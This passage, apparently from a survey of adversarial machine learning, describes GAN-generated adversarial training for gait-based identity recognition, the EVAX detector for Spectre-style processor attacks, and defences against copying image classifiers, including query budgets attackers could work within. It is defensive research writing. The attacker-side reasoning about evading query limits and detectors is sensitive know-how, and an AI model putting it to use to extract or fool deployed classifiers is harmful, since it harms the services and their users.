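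*Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, first published in 2023, trained a classifier on generated attacks. The classifier identifies nine people from the way they walk, using the positions of 13 joints in three successive frames of laser-scanner recordings. There was little real data, so the researchers retrained a GAN with the AT-GAN method to produce skeletons that the classifier mislabels. They then added these skeletons to the classifier's training set.

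The classifier's accuracy on attacked recordings rose by 6.7 to 24.0 percentage points across five attacks that were not used in training. Much of this gain may come from the classifier making fewer ordinary mistakes, since its accuracy on clean recordings also rose, from 66.5% to 71.5%.

A second comparison better separates the effect of adversarial samples from that of extra data. It started with a classifier already trained on ordinary GAN-made skeletons, which had 72.2% accuracy. Adding the adversarial skeletons barely changed its clean accuracy but raised its accuracy under FGSM and PGD by 5.4 and 6.1 points. Its accuracy under random noise rose by only 1.0 point, compared with 24.0 for the first classifier. Adversarial samples therefore seem to add some robustness beyond what extra data provides, though the study doesn't compare them with PGD training.

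### Detecting attacks on processors

Training on generated attacks may work better when the examples don't have to look right to a person. *EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) uses a GAN to train a detector for attacks on processors. Attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown exploit the way a processor runs instructions before it has determined whether they are needed, and can leak secret data. Permanent protection slows every program down, so EVAX turns protection on only when its detector finds signs of an attack.

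The detector reads 145 processor counters that record events such as cancelled instructions. The generator receives random numbers and the name of an attack type, and outputs a list of counter values. The discriminator learns to tell these lists from recordings of real programs. After training, the researchers add the generated lists to the real data and train a separate detector on both. They can't use the discriminator as the detector because it has learned to separate real samples from generated ones, not safe programs from attacks.

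In simulations with 1.2 million samples from tools that create evasive attacks, EVAX scored 0.985 and an earlier detector scored 0.797 on a detection measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. EVAX raised about four false alarms per million instructions. Turning on one form of protection only when needed reduced its performance overhead from 74% to 3.46%.

EVAX also detected several kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training data, but three others leaked data before it reacted. It detected those three at least 99% of the time once its training data included examples. A generator can fill gaps between known attacks, but it has no information about an attack that affects the counters in a completely new way.

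### Making a classifier harder to copy

Robust training and purification change how a classifier responds to adversarial examples. A service can also try to stop attackers from building the substitute model they would use to make those examples. It can limit the number of queries, reveal less in each answer, or look for suspicious customers, but each measure also affects honest users.

Query limits work best against the early copying attacks. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day, the 20 million queries that DaST used on the Azure classifier would take almost five and a half years. An attacker who pretrains the substitute on diffusion-generated images could make 200,000 queries in 20 days, or get a less accurate copy in one day. A limit low enough to stop that attacker would also shut out a business that classifies thousands of pictures a day.

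Returning only labels has also become a less effective defence. It made DaST much less successful but hardly affected Sun and colleagues' later attack. It also withholds confidence scores from honest users, such as a hospital that might need them to decide which scans a doctor should check.

Rounding the probabilities is a milder option. If a small change to an image moves a probability from 0.7012 to 0.7018, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.70 both times. This interferes with attacks that estimate gradients from tiny differences, such as *MAZE*, but not with those that use the copy's own gradients. Adding noise to the probabilities can disrupt more kinds of attack. If the service keeps the top class unchanged, honest users still get the same label, but they can no longer trust its probability.

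A service can also look for unusual queries. An untrained generator produces images that look like noise, which few customers would send, but images from a diffusion model look much more like ordinary photographs. False alarms are also a problem because attackers are rare. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is copying the classifier, and a detector catches 99% of copiers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag about 100 honest customers for every copier it caught.

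These measures may not stop an attacker who wants to fool the classifier on only a few images. Mahmood and Rathbun describe SurFree, an attack that needs only the labels the classifier returns and can make an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. Under a limit of 10,000 queries a day, an attacker could use it on at least 20 images daily without copying the classifier.
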